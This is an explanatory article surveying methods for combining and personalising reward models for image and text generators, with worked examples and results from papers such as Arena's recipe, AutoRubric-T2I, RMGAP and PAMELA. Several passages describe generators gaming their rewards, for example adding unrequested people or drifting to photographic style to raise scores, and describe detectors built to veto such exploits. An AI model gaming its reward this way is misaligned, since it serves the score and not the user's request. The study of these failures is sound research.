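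### A balance that no weighting picks

Suppose a generator can make three images, with these scores on two rewards:

| Image | First reward | Second reward | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three are on the Pareto front, since none dominates another. If the first reward has weight w, X scores w, Y scores 1 − w and Z scores 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighting picks Z. Yet someone who wants a picture that is both reasonably accurate and reasonably attractive may prefer Z, because X and Y each fail completely on one count. A rule that judged each image by its lower score would pick Z, as would some of the gates and vetoes that developers use with written criteria.

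With a KL penalty, the generator can still produce Z. If the reference model produces all three outputs equally often, a generator tuned with equal weights and β = 0.1 produces Z about 16% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost never does.

Average scores can hide the problem. A generator that makes X half the time and Y the other half averages 0.5 on both rewards, so it appears to beat one that always makes Z. The fronts in these papers plot averages over many outputs, so a good front doesn't guarantee that any single image is balanced.

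Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, work with individual images instead. For each prompt, they generate 50 images, score them on four rewards and keep those that no other image dominates, which form the Pareto front. Training then moves the scores of worse images toward this front using optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move one set of points onto another. An image like Z is on the front, so it can serve as a target.

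Using a separate front for each prompt is also meant to reduce reward hacking. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, and Ba and colleagues argue that pushing all of them toward the same high target encourages hacking on the prompts that cannot reach it. Combining rewards only partly prevents hacking, so GPT-4o also inspects images during training and removes rewards that seem to be causing damage.

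The four rewards were CLIP and ICT, which measure prompt match, and HPS and HP, which predict human preference. After GPT-4o removed CLIP and HPS, training continued with the other two. The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The first two columns show how often each version's image scored higher than the untuned model's on all four rewards, and how often it scored lower on all four. The last column comes from ten annotators who compared images for 300 other prompts.

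| Tuning method | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Annotators preferring Pareto-guided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| Weighted sum (ICT 2, HP 3, CLIP 2, HPS 3) | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 11.2% | 3.7% | 74.2% |
| Pareto-guided | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

The human judgements make this stronger evidence than automatic scores alone. However, the method improved all four scores for only about one image in six. Annotators also preferred it by a much smaller margin over HP alone than over the weighted sum, which suggests that a good part of the gain comes from dropping weak rewards. The method also produces one generator with no weights for a user to set. It may find better compromises, but it doesn't identify which one a particular person prefers.

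### What a reward model already encodes

A single reward model might already contain information about several qualities, and developers could use that information to build more rewards. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this for language models with a benchmark called MRMBench.

A typical language reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, then combines them into a score. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a simple classifier on these lists to predict human labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the classifier succeeds, the reward model has encoded that quality. The easy version of the task has two labels for each quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

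Huo and colleagues compared reward models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The best one averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, where it scored 87.3% for harmlessness but only 51.5% for correctness. They conclude that reward models do poorly at capturing several dimensions at once.

Some of the high scores may be weak evidence about the reward models. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, as they would if their classifiers always chose the more common label. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a baseline without reward training, averaged 75.2% on the easy version, so much of the information seems to come from the underlying language model.

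The test also can't show that a reward model uses what it encodes. The final score could be independent of harmlessness even if a classifier can read harmlessness from the same numbers. Still, Huo and colleagues found that results on MRMBench correlated strongly with how well language models performed after tuning on the reward models. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing a reward model, and the encoded qualities might provide extra rewards to weight. However, MRMBench covers only six qualities of text, and developers need labelled examples for each.

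### Qualities outside the set

No weighting can account for a quality that none of the rewards measures. If two images score the same on every reward, they score the same on every weighted sum, even if one has the seven birds that the user asked for and the other has six. If the image with six birds scores slightly higher on aesthetics and the same on everything else, it gets the higher total under every weighting that gives aesthetics a positive weight.

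Adding general reward models helps little when they share a bias, such as one against blurred or gloomy pictures. MCDPO lets a user ask for an image that loses on aesthetics, but an image can lose in many ways, most of them unrelated to the blur or gloom the user wanted.

In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to cover more qualities by listing them. Working with painting experts, they divided the quality of a painting into seven broad dimensions, such as composition and colour relations, and then into 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes. A painting can have both good and bad attributes. For instance, it may have a clear circular composition but feel closed in because nothing breaks the circle. An automated agent used the list to label 10,277 paintings.

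Their method first uses these labels to train an auxiliary image model to generate paintings from descriptions that include the attributes. For each noisy training image, this model then predicts one denoising step toward the positive attributes and another toward the negative ones. The final generator receives only a description of the content and learns to follow the first prediction and avoid the second. Users therefore don't need to know the experts' vocabulary, but they also can't choose which attributes to apply.

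The labelling agent counted an average of 5.84 negative attributes per painting from the original SDXL, 5.79 after ordinary DPO and 5.18 after the new method. For FLUX, the averages were 5.12, 4.40 and 3.78. Since the same agent labelled the training data and judged the results, some of the improvement may reflect biases in its labelling.

The detailed list of attributes also contributed less than keeping the seven dimensions separate. When Meng and colleagues averaged the dimensions into one score, SDXL's count stayed at 5.84. It fell to 5.27 when they gave each dimension a simple win or loss, and to 5.18 when they used the full set of attributes.

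The list also applies only to paintings, so product photographs or children's illustrations would require new criteria and labels. Even then, a user might want something the experts left out or counted as a fault.

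## Preferences written as instructions and checklists

A developer can add a quality to a reward by describing it in words. Rewarding pictures with exactly seven birds, for example, doesn't require thousands of votes on pictures of birds, because a vision-language model, which researchers call the judge, can look at a picture and answer the question "Are there exactly seven birds?" A rubric reward is a weighted sum of the judge's answers, with one term for each criterion. An answer can be 1 for yes and 0 for no, or it can be the probability that the judge assigns to the word "yes", which separates a clear success from a borderline one. Suppose someone wants seven birds, visible film grain and no people, and the "yes" probabilities for a picture are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. With equal weights, the picture scores 0.68. If grain counts three times as much as each other criterion, it scores 0.49.

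Adding a criterion to a rubric reward requires writing a sentence instead of collecting a dataset, and the criteria can change from prompt to prompt or user to user. A criterion can also counteract a known bias. HPSv3 tends to give grainy photographs lower scores even when the prompt asks for grain, while the criterion "the image has visible film grain" rewards them. In principle, a rubric reward can cover any preference that someone can describe and a judge can check.

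Both conditions can fail. A judge that miscounts birds rewards the wrong picture, which leaves room for reward hacking. A judge's own preferences may also override the criterion. In addition, someone has to supply the criteria.

### Extracting rules from votes

AutoRubric-T2I, a method by Kao and colleagues, gets its criteria from people's choices. It starts with 256 pairs of images from the HPSv3 or Pick-a-Pic data. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash explains why the voter might have preferred the winner and turns the explanation into general rules. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gives every image a "yes" probability for every rule.

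The next step is to find out which rules predict the votes. Kao and colleagues put the rubric score into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)))

Here dⱼ is A's "yes" probability on rule j minus B's, and wⱼ is the weight of that rule. The weights are fitted to the 256 votes by ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on their total size, which pushes the weights of weak or redundant rules to exactly zero. The method keeps the 20 rules with the largest positive weights, looks for pairs they still rank wrongly, prompts Gemini for the missing criterion and fits the weights again. It repeats this for ten rounds.

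The table shows pairwise accuracy on the text-to-image part of the benchmark MMRB2, which has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs, and on the test sets of the two vote collections. Ties count as half correct for the judges that score one image at a time without rules.

| Scorer | MMRB2 | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one image at a time, no rules | 58.0% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rules from HPSv3 votes | 62.5% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
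| Gemini 3 Flash, one image at a time, no rules | 62.1% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing both images, no rules | 70.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, rules from HPSv3 votes | 70.8% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% | 67.3% | 74.0% |

Rules helped both judges, but the choice of judge mattered more. On MMRB2, the rules raised the small judge's score by 4.5 points, and replacing it with Gemini added another 8.3. Gemini did equally well without rules when it could compare the two images directly. The rules are useful mainly because reinforcement learning needs a score for each image, and judges are much worse at scoring images one at a time than at comparing them.

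Kao and colleagues also used the rules and the small judge to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On short prompts from TIIF, a test of instruction following, the generator's score rose from 65.3% to 71.6%, compared with 68.8% after tuning on HPSv3 itself. One prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator tuned on HPSv3 added a person and still got a high HPSv3 score, while the one tuned on the rules showed only the two objects. Thirty annotators also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is encouraging, though 20 prompts is a small sample.

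The method doesn't capture the preferences of more kinds of people, because the rules come from pooled votes and every user gets the same 20 rules with the same weights. It produces a general reward model that people can read, which has some value because a developer can spot a rule that favours bright colours and delete it. But Gemini's explanations of the votes are guesses, and a rule can predict votes without being the reason for them. The judge also has to answer 20 questions about each image, so tuning on 40,000 images takes 800,000 calls.

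### Arena's recipe

Checklists can also cover what votes leave out. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combine votes and checklists in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of these researchers work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images from two unnamed generators.

The recipe starts with a Bradley-Terry reward model, which Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million Arena preference votes on images from over 100 generators. HPSv3 had less than a quarter as many comparisons.

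The faithfulness checklist covers what the image should contain. Before training, Gemini breaks each of 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, 18 per prompt on average. The questions depend on one another, so if an image contains no cassettes, the question about where they are also counts as "no". The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

The constraint checklist covers what the image should leave out, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. Extra content is a fault only if the user wanted exactly what the prompt describes. An image for "cat in red moccasins" could reasonably include a garden or a sofa, but one for "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" should show only the ship. Gemini therefore labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and a gate applies the constraint score only to strict prompts, about 31% of the total. Gemini agreed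 with human labels on whether a prompt was strict for 89.5% of the 400 prompts checked, but it missed 22 of the 122 that people considered strict.

Each score has its own scale, so the recipe standardises them separately. It subtracts the average for the current training batch and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Finally, detectors check for known exploits. Ban and colleagues tuned a generator without detectors, examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring problems: unrequested, garbled text, and photographic realism where the prompt asked for a drawing. The text detector checks a single image. The realism detector compares the image with the original generator's image for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from one image. It applies only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

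A detector can't add to the reward. It can only veto a positive preference score:

reward = z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g · z(constraints)

The gate g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. If a detector finds an exploit, a positive z(preference) becomes zero and a negative one stays the same. All three weights are 1.

One of Ban and colleagues' example prompts is for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Gemini labelled it strict and wrote 16 faithfulness questions and 5 constraint questions. The generator could make a striking image that has no cassettes and uses photographic shading. That image would fail three faithfulness questions, two about cassettes and one about the colouring-book style, and two constraint questions, one that lists the required objects and one about style. The standardised scores below are invented for illustration.

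| Part of the reward | Result | Without a veto | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Well above average | +1.5 | 0 |
| Faithfulness | 13 of 16 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Constraints | 3 of 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Training then subtracts the average total of other images for the same prompt from this total, divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the batch and converts the result to a weight between 0 and 1. A weight above 0.5 moves the generator toward the image, and a lower weight moves it away. If the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the image gets a weight of 0.54 without the veto and 0.44 with it, so the veto makes training discourage an image it would otherwise have encouraged.

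### What each part of the recipe adds

Ban and colleagues applied the recipe to FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred the tuned generator's image to the original's on 1,000 Arena prompts. The Arena model is the only preference reward used outside the first row.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
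|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with stages for object and text checks | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Adding gated constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Adding vetoes as well | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Averaging the parameters of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

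When trained with the preference reward alone, the generator was no better than the original according to Gemini and worse according to GPT-5.4. The preference score kept rising and Gemini's grades for aesthetics did not fall, but the images matched their prompts less and less well. Replacing the Arena model with PickScore gave a similar result. Five million votes did not prevent the problem, because each vote records only which image someone preferred overall, and people may prefer a better-looking image even if it is missing an object.

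More votes did help once the checklists were in place. With preference and gated constraints, the win rate was 53.7% with a preference model trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

Further comparisons tested how the recipe combines its parts. The win rates are Gemini's.

| Design choice | Alternative | With Arena reward | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on strict prompts only | Constraints on all prompts | 64.2% against 60.5% | 58.1% against 52.0% |
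| Detectors only where they apply | Detectors on all prompts | 63.5% against 55.9% | 57.1% against 57.0% |
| Detectors as vetoes | Passing a detector earns reward | 63.5% against 52.6% | 57.1% against 41.9% |
| Averaging generators from two recipes | Averaging two checkpoints from one run | 66.0% against 64.4% | 62.6% against 56.1% |

The evidence is strongest for using the detectors as vetoes. When passing a detector earned reward, the generator did much worse with either preference model, probably because it learned to satisfy the detectors instead of the user. The other effects are less certain. Gating the constraints had almost no benefit in GPT-5.4's judgments when training used the Arena reward, and vetoes alone didn't raise the average win rate. Ban and colleagues ran each setting once, and for each run they reported the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts.

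The judge is a possible weak point. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers all the checklist questions and runs the detectors, and the preference reward also starts from it. If it can't detect a certain kind of distortion, the whole method may miss it. The detectors also cover only exploits that people had already noticed.

The final test was the leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which generator made each image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Given the margins of error, the true win rate is probably between 57% and 62%. The recipe without vetoes raised a second generator, Ideogram 4, from 1,204 to 1,224. For Ideogram 4, the preference reward without checklists won only 26.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini, even though every Ideogram run also had a reward for rendering text correctly.

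These votes come from real people, so they are better evidence than most results in this field. But the votes used to train the preference reward, the prompts used for tuning and the final votes all came from Arena. The leaderboard therefore shows that the gain holds for new votes on the same platform, but not whether it holds for people whose tastes differ from those of Arena's users. An average rating also can't show whether some Arena users got worse images.

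A test on 791 prompts from outside Arena suggests that part of the gain is specific to the platform. With Gemini as the judge, the full recipe still won 60.1% of comparisons. But gated constraints added less than 1 point to preference and faithfulness on these prompts, compared with more than 5 on Arena prompts. Ban and colleagues suggest that the outside prompts are simpler and contain fewer requirements.

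### Do reward models follow a stated preference?

Arena's checklists mostly describe what a prompt asks for. To cover diverse preferences, the same judge must also rank the same two outputs in opposite orders when two people want different things. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, two outputs and a criterion written in free-form text. For example, one explanation of quantum superposition uses wave functions and another compares it to a spinning coin. The first is better if the criterion is formal definitions and equations, and the second if it is an intuitive picture for readers without a technical background.

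The benchmark has 3,725 human-labelled pairs across nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students, who also co-wrote the paper, wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. The labels are therefore fairly clean, but the benchmark leaves out cases where people interpret the same criterion differently.

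Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model that takes the criterion as an input. They trained it on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o had written a criterion. The table gives accuracy when the reward model can choose either output or a tie. The overall figure averages accuracy over the tasks each model supports.

| Reward model | Overall | Text answers | Generated images |
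|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.1% | 77.2% | 59.1% |
| Omni-Reward | 65.4% | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Omni-Reward without the GPT-4o criteria | 58.7% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| HPSv2 | 54.0% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| PickScore | 53.0% | 42.9% | 60.1% |

Training on written criteria raised accuracy on text by 20 points. The benefit also seems to carry over to new kinds of material. Omni-Reward had no audio in its training data, yet it reached 70.6% on answers about audio clips, compared with 60.5% for the model it started from.

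HPSv2 beat every other model in the test on generated images, although it learned from ordinary votes rather than written criteria. Training on criteria didn't help Omni-Reward on these images. The likely explanation for both results is that most of the image criteria favour the image people would prefer anyway. One of them, for example, is a balanced, symmetrical face "to enhance aesthetic appeal". A reward model can do well on such items without using the criterion, so the image score is weak evidence of whether it adapts to different people.

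Jin and colleagues also asked two language models which output they preferred without giving them a criterion, then compared their accuracy on items where the criterion agreed with that preference and items where it conflicted. Accuracy was 18.5% lower on the conflicting items for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini. A judge's own preference therefore affects its answers even when the instructions are explicit. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow criteria better, but the same comparison would be a good test for any judge.

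The judges also did much worse when they scored outputs one at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 71.6% to 53.3%, and the other five models in this comparison fell by 18 to 29 points. This matters for tuning, which usually relies on scores for individual outputs.

### RMGAP: the same four answers, four different users

A benchmark can rule out success through general taste by making each answer the best choice for some users. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this for text. Each of its 1,097 instances has four answers to the same question in different styles, and each answer has a prompt that makes it the best of the four.

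Language models did most of the construction:

1. Zhou and Li took questions from existing datasets for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and removed duplicates and any that already assigned the model a role.
2. They described style on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels. The four styles for a question had to differ from one another by at least eight levels in total.
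3. Seven language models wrote the answers.
4. A model then saw all four answers and wrote a prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that answer would be the right choice.
5. Models paraphrased each prompt twice, giving 12 prompts per instance and 13,164 in total.

One instance is about the meaning of "armed robbery". A terse, formal answer goes with a prompt from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents, and a long, casual answer goes with a prompt about explaining the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

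Two language models checked the quality of the answers and prompts, and a third settled disagreements. Zhou and Li also tested the mathematics and code for correctness, so that reasoning answers would differ only in style. They inspected 20% of the instances themselves.

Each answer is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ranks the four answers in the same order for every prompt gets exactly 25% on best-of-four and 50% on pairs. To score higher, a model has to change its ranking in response to the prompt.

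Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The table shows some of them, including the best on each accuracy measure. The last column shows how often a reward model ranked all four answers in the same order for a prompt and both its paraphrases, as a share of cases.

| Reward model | Best-of-four | Pairwise | Same ranking for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
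| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 46.75% | 67.83% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes" | 43.82% | 66.81% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, scores from 1 to 10 | 34.61% | 58.08% | 40.01% |
| Tulu 3 8B, score implied by DPO | 31.07% | 55.38% | 58.76% |

The best model picked the intended answer about half the time, which is twice the chance rate but poor for a task where the prompt describes what the user needs. One reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 25.15%, so it barely responded to the prompts. Some models that gave scores from 1 to 10 did worse than chance, down to 9.59%, partly because Zhou and Li count ties as errors and whole-number scores often tie.

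How a model produced its scores mattered more than its size. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained specifically as a reward model, matched a language model about 30 times its size and gave far more stable rankings. A judge whose ranking changes when the user rephrases a request gives a noisy training signal, even if its average accuracy is good. The best reward models were also weaker on writing and reasoning than on chat and safety. For Skywork-Reward-V2, best-of-four accuracy was 56.11% on chat and 41.96% on reasoning.

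The 49.27% score is limited evidence of how well reward models serve diverse people. The preferences didn't come from users. A language model matched prompts with answers, and other language models approved the matches. Zhou and Li don't report how often people would choose the intended answer, so the highest achievable score could be well below 100%. The strongest judges in the test were open models from 2025, and current models might do better. The benchmark also covers only English and only preferences about style, not differences in values or in what an answer should contain.

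In another respect, the test is too easy. Its prompts spell out the preference, or at least the situation behind it, whereas a real user may type "what is armed robbery?" and expect an answer at the right level. A reward model could score 100% on RMGAP and still be unable to infer what that user wants. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones would be, because a reward model that misses a preference in the prompt is unlikely to serve someone who leaves it out.

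### Preferences that people can't put into words

People don't always know why they prefer one picture to another. In Mannering and colleagues' study of faces, participants tended to rank attractive faces higher even when the instructions asked about image quality. If those participants had written down their criteria, they might have listed sharpness and realism, and a judge that followed the list would have predicted some of their choices incorrectly.

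Written rules can capture much of what voters' preferences have in common. With 20 rules and a strong judge, Kao and colleagues came within 4 points of HPSv3 on HPSv3's own test set, using 256 votes instead of more than a million. The remaining gap could come from tastes that the rules don't express or from the judge's errors. But shared taste is the easiest kind to describe, because the same reasons come up in many people's votes.

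Arena's results show that tuning on a checklist can neglect preferences the user leaves out. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on the faithfulness checklist alone, its images lost detail, and Gemini rated the original model's images better nearly two thirds of the time. A list of requested objects doesn't cover light, texture or composition. Adding the preference reward helped, but where the checklist is silent, that reward favours what the average voter likes. Someone who wants muted colours and empty space, and can't explain why one such picture works and another doesn't, gets little help from either the checklist or the reward. That person can still choose between pictures, and a record of those choices may reveal a preference they could never have written as a rule.

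## Predicting one person's preferences from a few examples

A personalised reward model gives an output a score that depends on who is judging it. Training a separate model for each user would take far more choices than most people will ever make, so the usual approach divides the work. Choices from many people teach the model a set of shared features, and a new person's choices only determine how much weight each feature gets:

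r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x) = w_u1 φ₁(x) + … + w_ud φ_d(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of output x's scores on the d features, and w_u is user u's list of weights. Suppose there are two features, vivid colour and empty space. Ana's weights are 1 and 0.5, and Ben's are −0.5 and 1.

| Image | Vivid colour | Empty space | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

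The Bradley-Terry formula gives Ana a 73% chance of choosing A and Ben an 85% chance of choosing B. A and B are a conflict pair, two outputs that two people rank in opposite orders. A general reward model must rank the pair wrongly for either Ana or Ben.

Ben only has to choose between pairs of images. Logistic regression then finds the weights that make his choices most probable, even if he doesn't know that he likes empty space. AutoRubric-T2I fits the weights of its rules the same way, but to everyone's votes at once.

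The formula is the same weighted sum used by methods that combine fixed rewards, except that here the features come from people's choices, the user never has to set a weight, and weights can be negative. In both cases, the weighted sum can't capture a quality that no feature measures.

### Reward features and the number of raters

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) replace the single output of a language reward model with d outputs, one for each feature. They train the model on choices labelled with an anonymous rater number, so that it learns the features and each rater's weights on them together. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights. This assumes that people judge by the same qualities and differ in how much they like or dislike each one.

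They also prove a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss across the whole population:

gap ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within/n + V_between))]

m is the number of raters and n is the number of choices from each rater. V_within measures how much the loss varies among one rater's choices, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The loss runs from 0 to 1.

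The number of choices per rater, n, divides only V_within. To see how much this matters, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 5%, values invented for illustration:

| Raters | Choices from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Collecting more choices from the same 100 people hardly improves the bound, no matter how many are added, but spreading 10,000 choices over more people improves it a lot. By this standard, HPSv2's dataset looks poorly designed, because its data came from only 57 contractors. The bound also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population, and a team of contractors is not a random sample.

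The formula applies to a reward model fixed in advance. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound that also grows with the model's flexibility, but only logarithmically. A dataset for personalisation needs several choices from each of many people, although both bounds, taken literally, favour one choice per rater, because a single choice reveals very little about a person's weights.

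Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their preferences. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten choices in the prompt. Refitting only the last layer of a general reward model didn't help either, so it seems important to distinguish between raters while the model learns the features.

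The simulated users suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums of a few features, as the method assumes. A harder test used eight or ten public reward models as the users. Barreto and colleagues left out one model at a time and fitted its weights from 50 choices. The method matched or beat a general reward model in most cases. But each of these reward models is an average over many people, so neither test shows how well the method predicts an individual's preferences.

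### PAL and typical tastes

PAL, the method of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, makes a stronger assumption about how people differ. In one version, each user has an ideal point, and an output's score falls with its squared distance from that point:

r_u(x) = −‖f(x) − f(a_u)‖²

a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The function f places outputs on a shared map where similar ones lie close together. The points p₁ to p_K are prototypes, or typical tastes, which the model learns from everyone's choices. A user's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the model represents each user as a blend of the prototypes.

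An ideal point can describe someone who likes moderately vivid colour, whereas a single weight on vividness can only favour more of it or less. A weighted sum can express the same taste if it also includes the square of vividness. If v is vividness and a is the ideal amount, the ideal-point score is −(v − a)² = −v² + 2av − a². The last term is the same for every image, so it cancels in comparisons and leaves a weighted sum of v and v².

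The more serious restriction is that PAL must describe each person as a blend of prototypes. If the two prototypes are "bright and busy" and "muted and sparse", no blend of them describes someone who wants bright, sparse pictures. But PAL has only K weights to fit for a new user, so it needs very few of their choices. A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so the same person can want one style for a logo and another for a landscape.

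One test used a set of Reddit summaries but replaced the annotators' own preferences with an artificial rule, under which a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. PAL with two prototypes predicted 92.8% of the choices of users in its training data and 91.6% for new users who each supplied ten choices. A personalised version of DPO reached 91.1% for known users but only 54.6% for new ones. With two groups that differ in one obvious way, a few choices are enough to tell which group someone belongs to.

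Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real votes from Pick-a-Pic. They removed the 58% of test pairs that overlapped with PickScore's training or validation data. On the remaining 7,804 pairs, PAL was about 2% more accurate than PickScore when both were trained on the same version of the dataset. PAL had about 6 million trained parameters, compared with a billion for PickScore. However, this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

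### PAMELA: real people rating the same images

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, built PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images. Fifteen real people rated each image, and some of the raters are absent from the training data. Two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, made the images. Of these, 1,977 are in artistic styles and 3,100 look like photographs. About 200 people took part, rating one image at a time by moving a slider between "bad" and "excellent".

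| Part of the data | People | Ratings | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 156 | 50,222 | 3,554 |
| Test, people also in training | 82 | 9,735 | 914 |
| Test, new people | 27 | 2,470 | 914 |

None of the test images appear in training, so the last row tests new people and new images together.

The PAMELA predictor is a small network that takes the image, its prompt, a description of the rater (such as age and gender) and a learned list of numbers for that rater. Maerten and colleagues also trained it on existing ratings of artworks and photographs. A new person has no learned list, so the method builds one:

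1. The person rates 15 images.
2. The method averages numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher ratings.
3. It compares this average with the same average for everyone in the training data and finds the five most similar people.
4. It blends those five people's lists, giving more weight to the closer matches.

The method therefore assumes that a new person's taste resembles a mixture of known raters' tastes. PAL makes a similar assumption, but uses prototypes instead of actual raters.

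For the 27 new people, the predictor's pairwise accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3 and 59.8% for ImageReward. Personalisation may not account for all of the 2-point lead over HPSv3, because the PAMELA predictor was trained on ratings of images by the same two generators, while HPSv3 was used off the shelf. Without information about the rater, the predictor was also slightly better than HPSv3 at predicting average ratings (68.0% against 67.7%).

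Many of the predictor's errors are on pairs of images that the person rated about equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, its accuracy rose to nearly 80%, and its lead over HPSv3 widened slightly. But people rated each image separately, so the two images in a pair can have different subjects, such as a plate of food and a cathedral. A model can get such pairs right by learning which subjects someone likes, but that doesn't help it choose between two pictures of the same cathedral.

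Conflict pairs are a better test of personalisation. The predictor was right on 61.4% of them for people in the training data and on 55.2% for new people. A general reward model would get exactly 50% if the two sides of every disagreement counted equally, though it could do better if more of the votes fell on one side. So the predictor has learned something about individual taste, but it loses more than half of its advantage over 50% when the person is new.

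### Do people prefer the images made for them?

Maerten and colleagues then used the predictor to steer a generator. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev made an image from each, and the predictor scored the images for one user. The prompt behind the highest-scoring image became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. The generator's weights never changed. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with HPSv3 and with Q-Align, a general scorer of image quality.

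Six people then compared the images in pairs, without knowing how each was made. The study covered 18 prompts and 7,650 comparisons. The scores below are on the Elo scale, and the last column converts each difference into an expected win rate.

| Images tuned to | Score | Win rate against untuned |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (untuned) | 1016 | – |
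| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Images tuned to other participants are a good control because they went through the same predictor and procedure. They beat the untuned images by 22 points, a gain that doesn't depend on the viewer's individual taste. Tuning to the viewer added another 27 points, which means people would choose the image made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. This effect is small, but it accounts for just over half of the total improvement.

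All six participants were in the predictor's training data, so the study doesn't show that the method works for a new person. The accuracy on conflict pairs suggests that the gain from personalization would be smaller for someone new. The large number of comparisons makes the result precise only for these six people, and another six could have given a noticeably different result.

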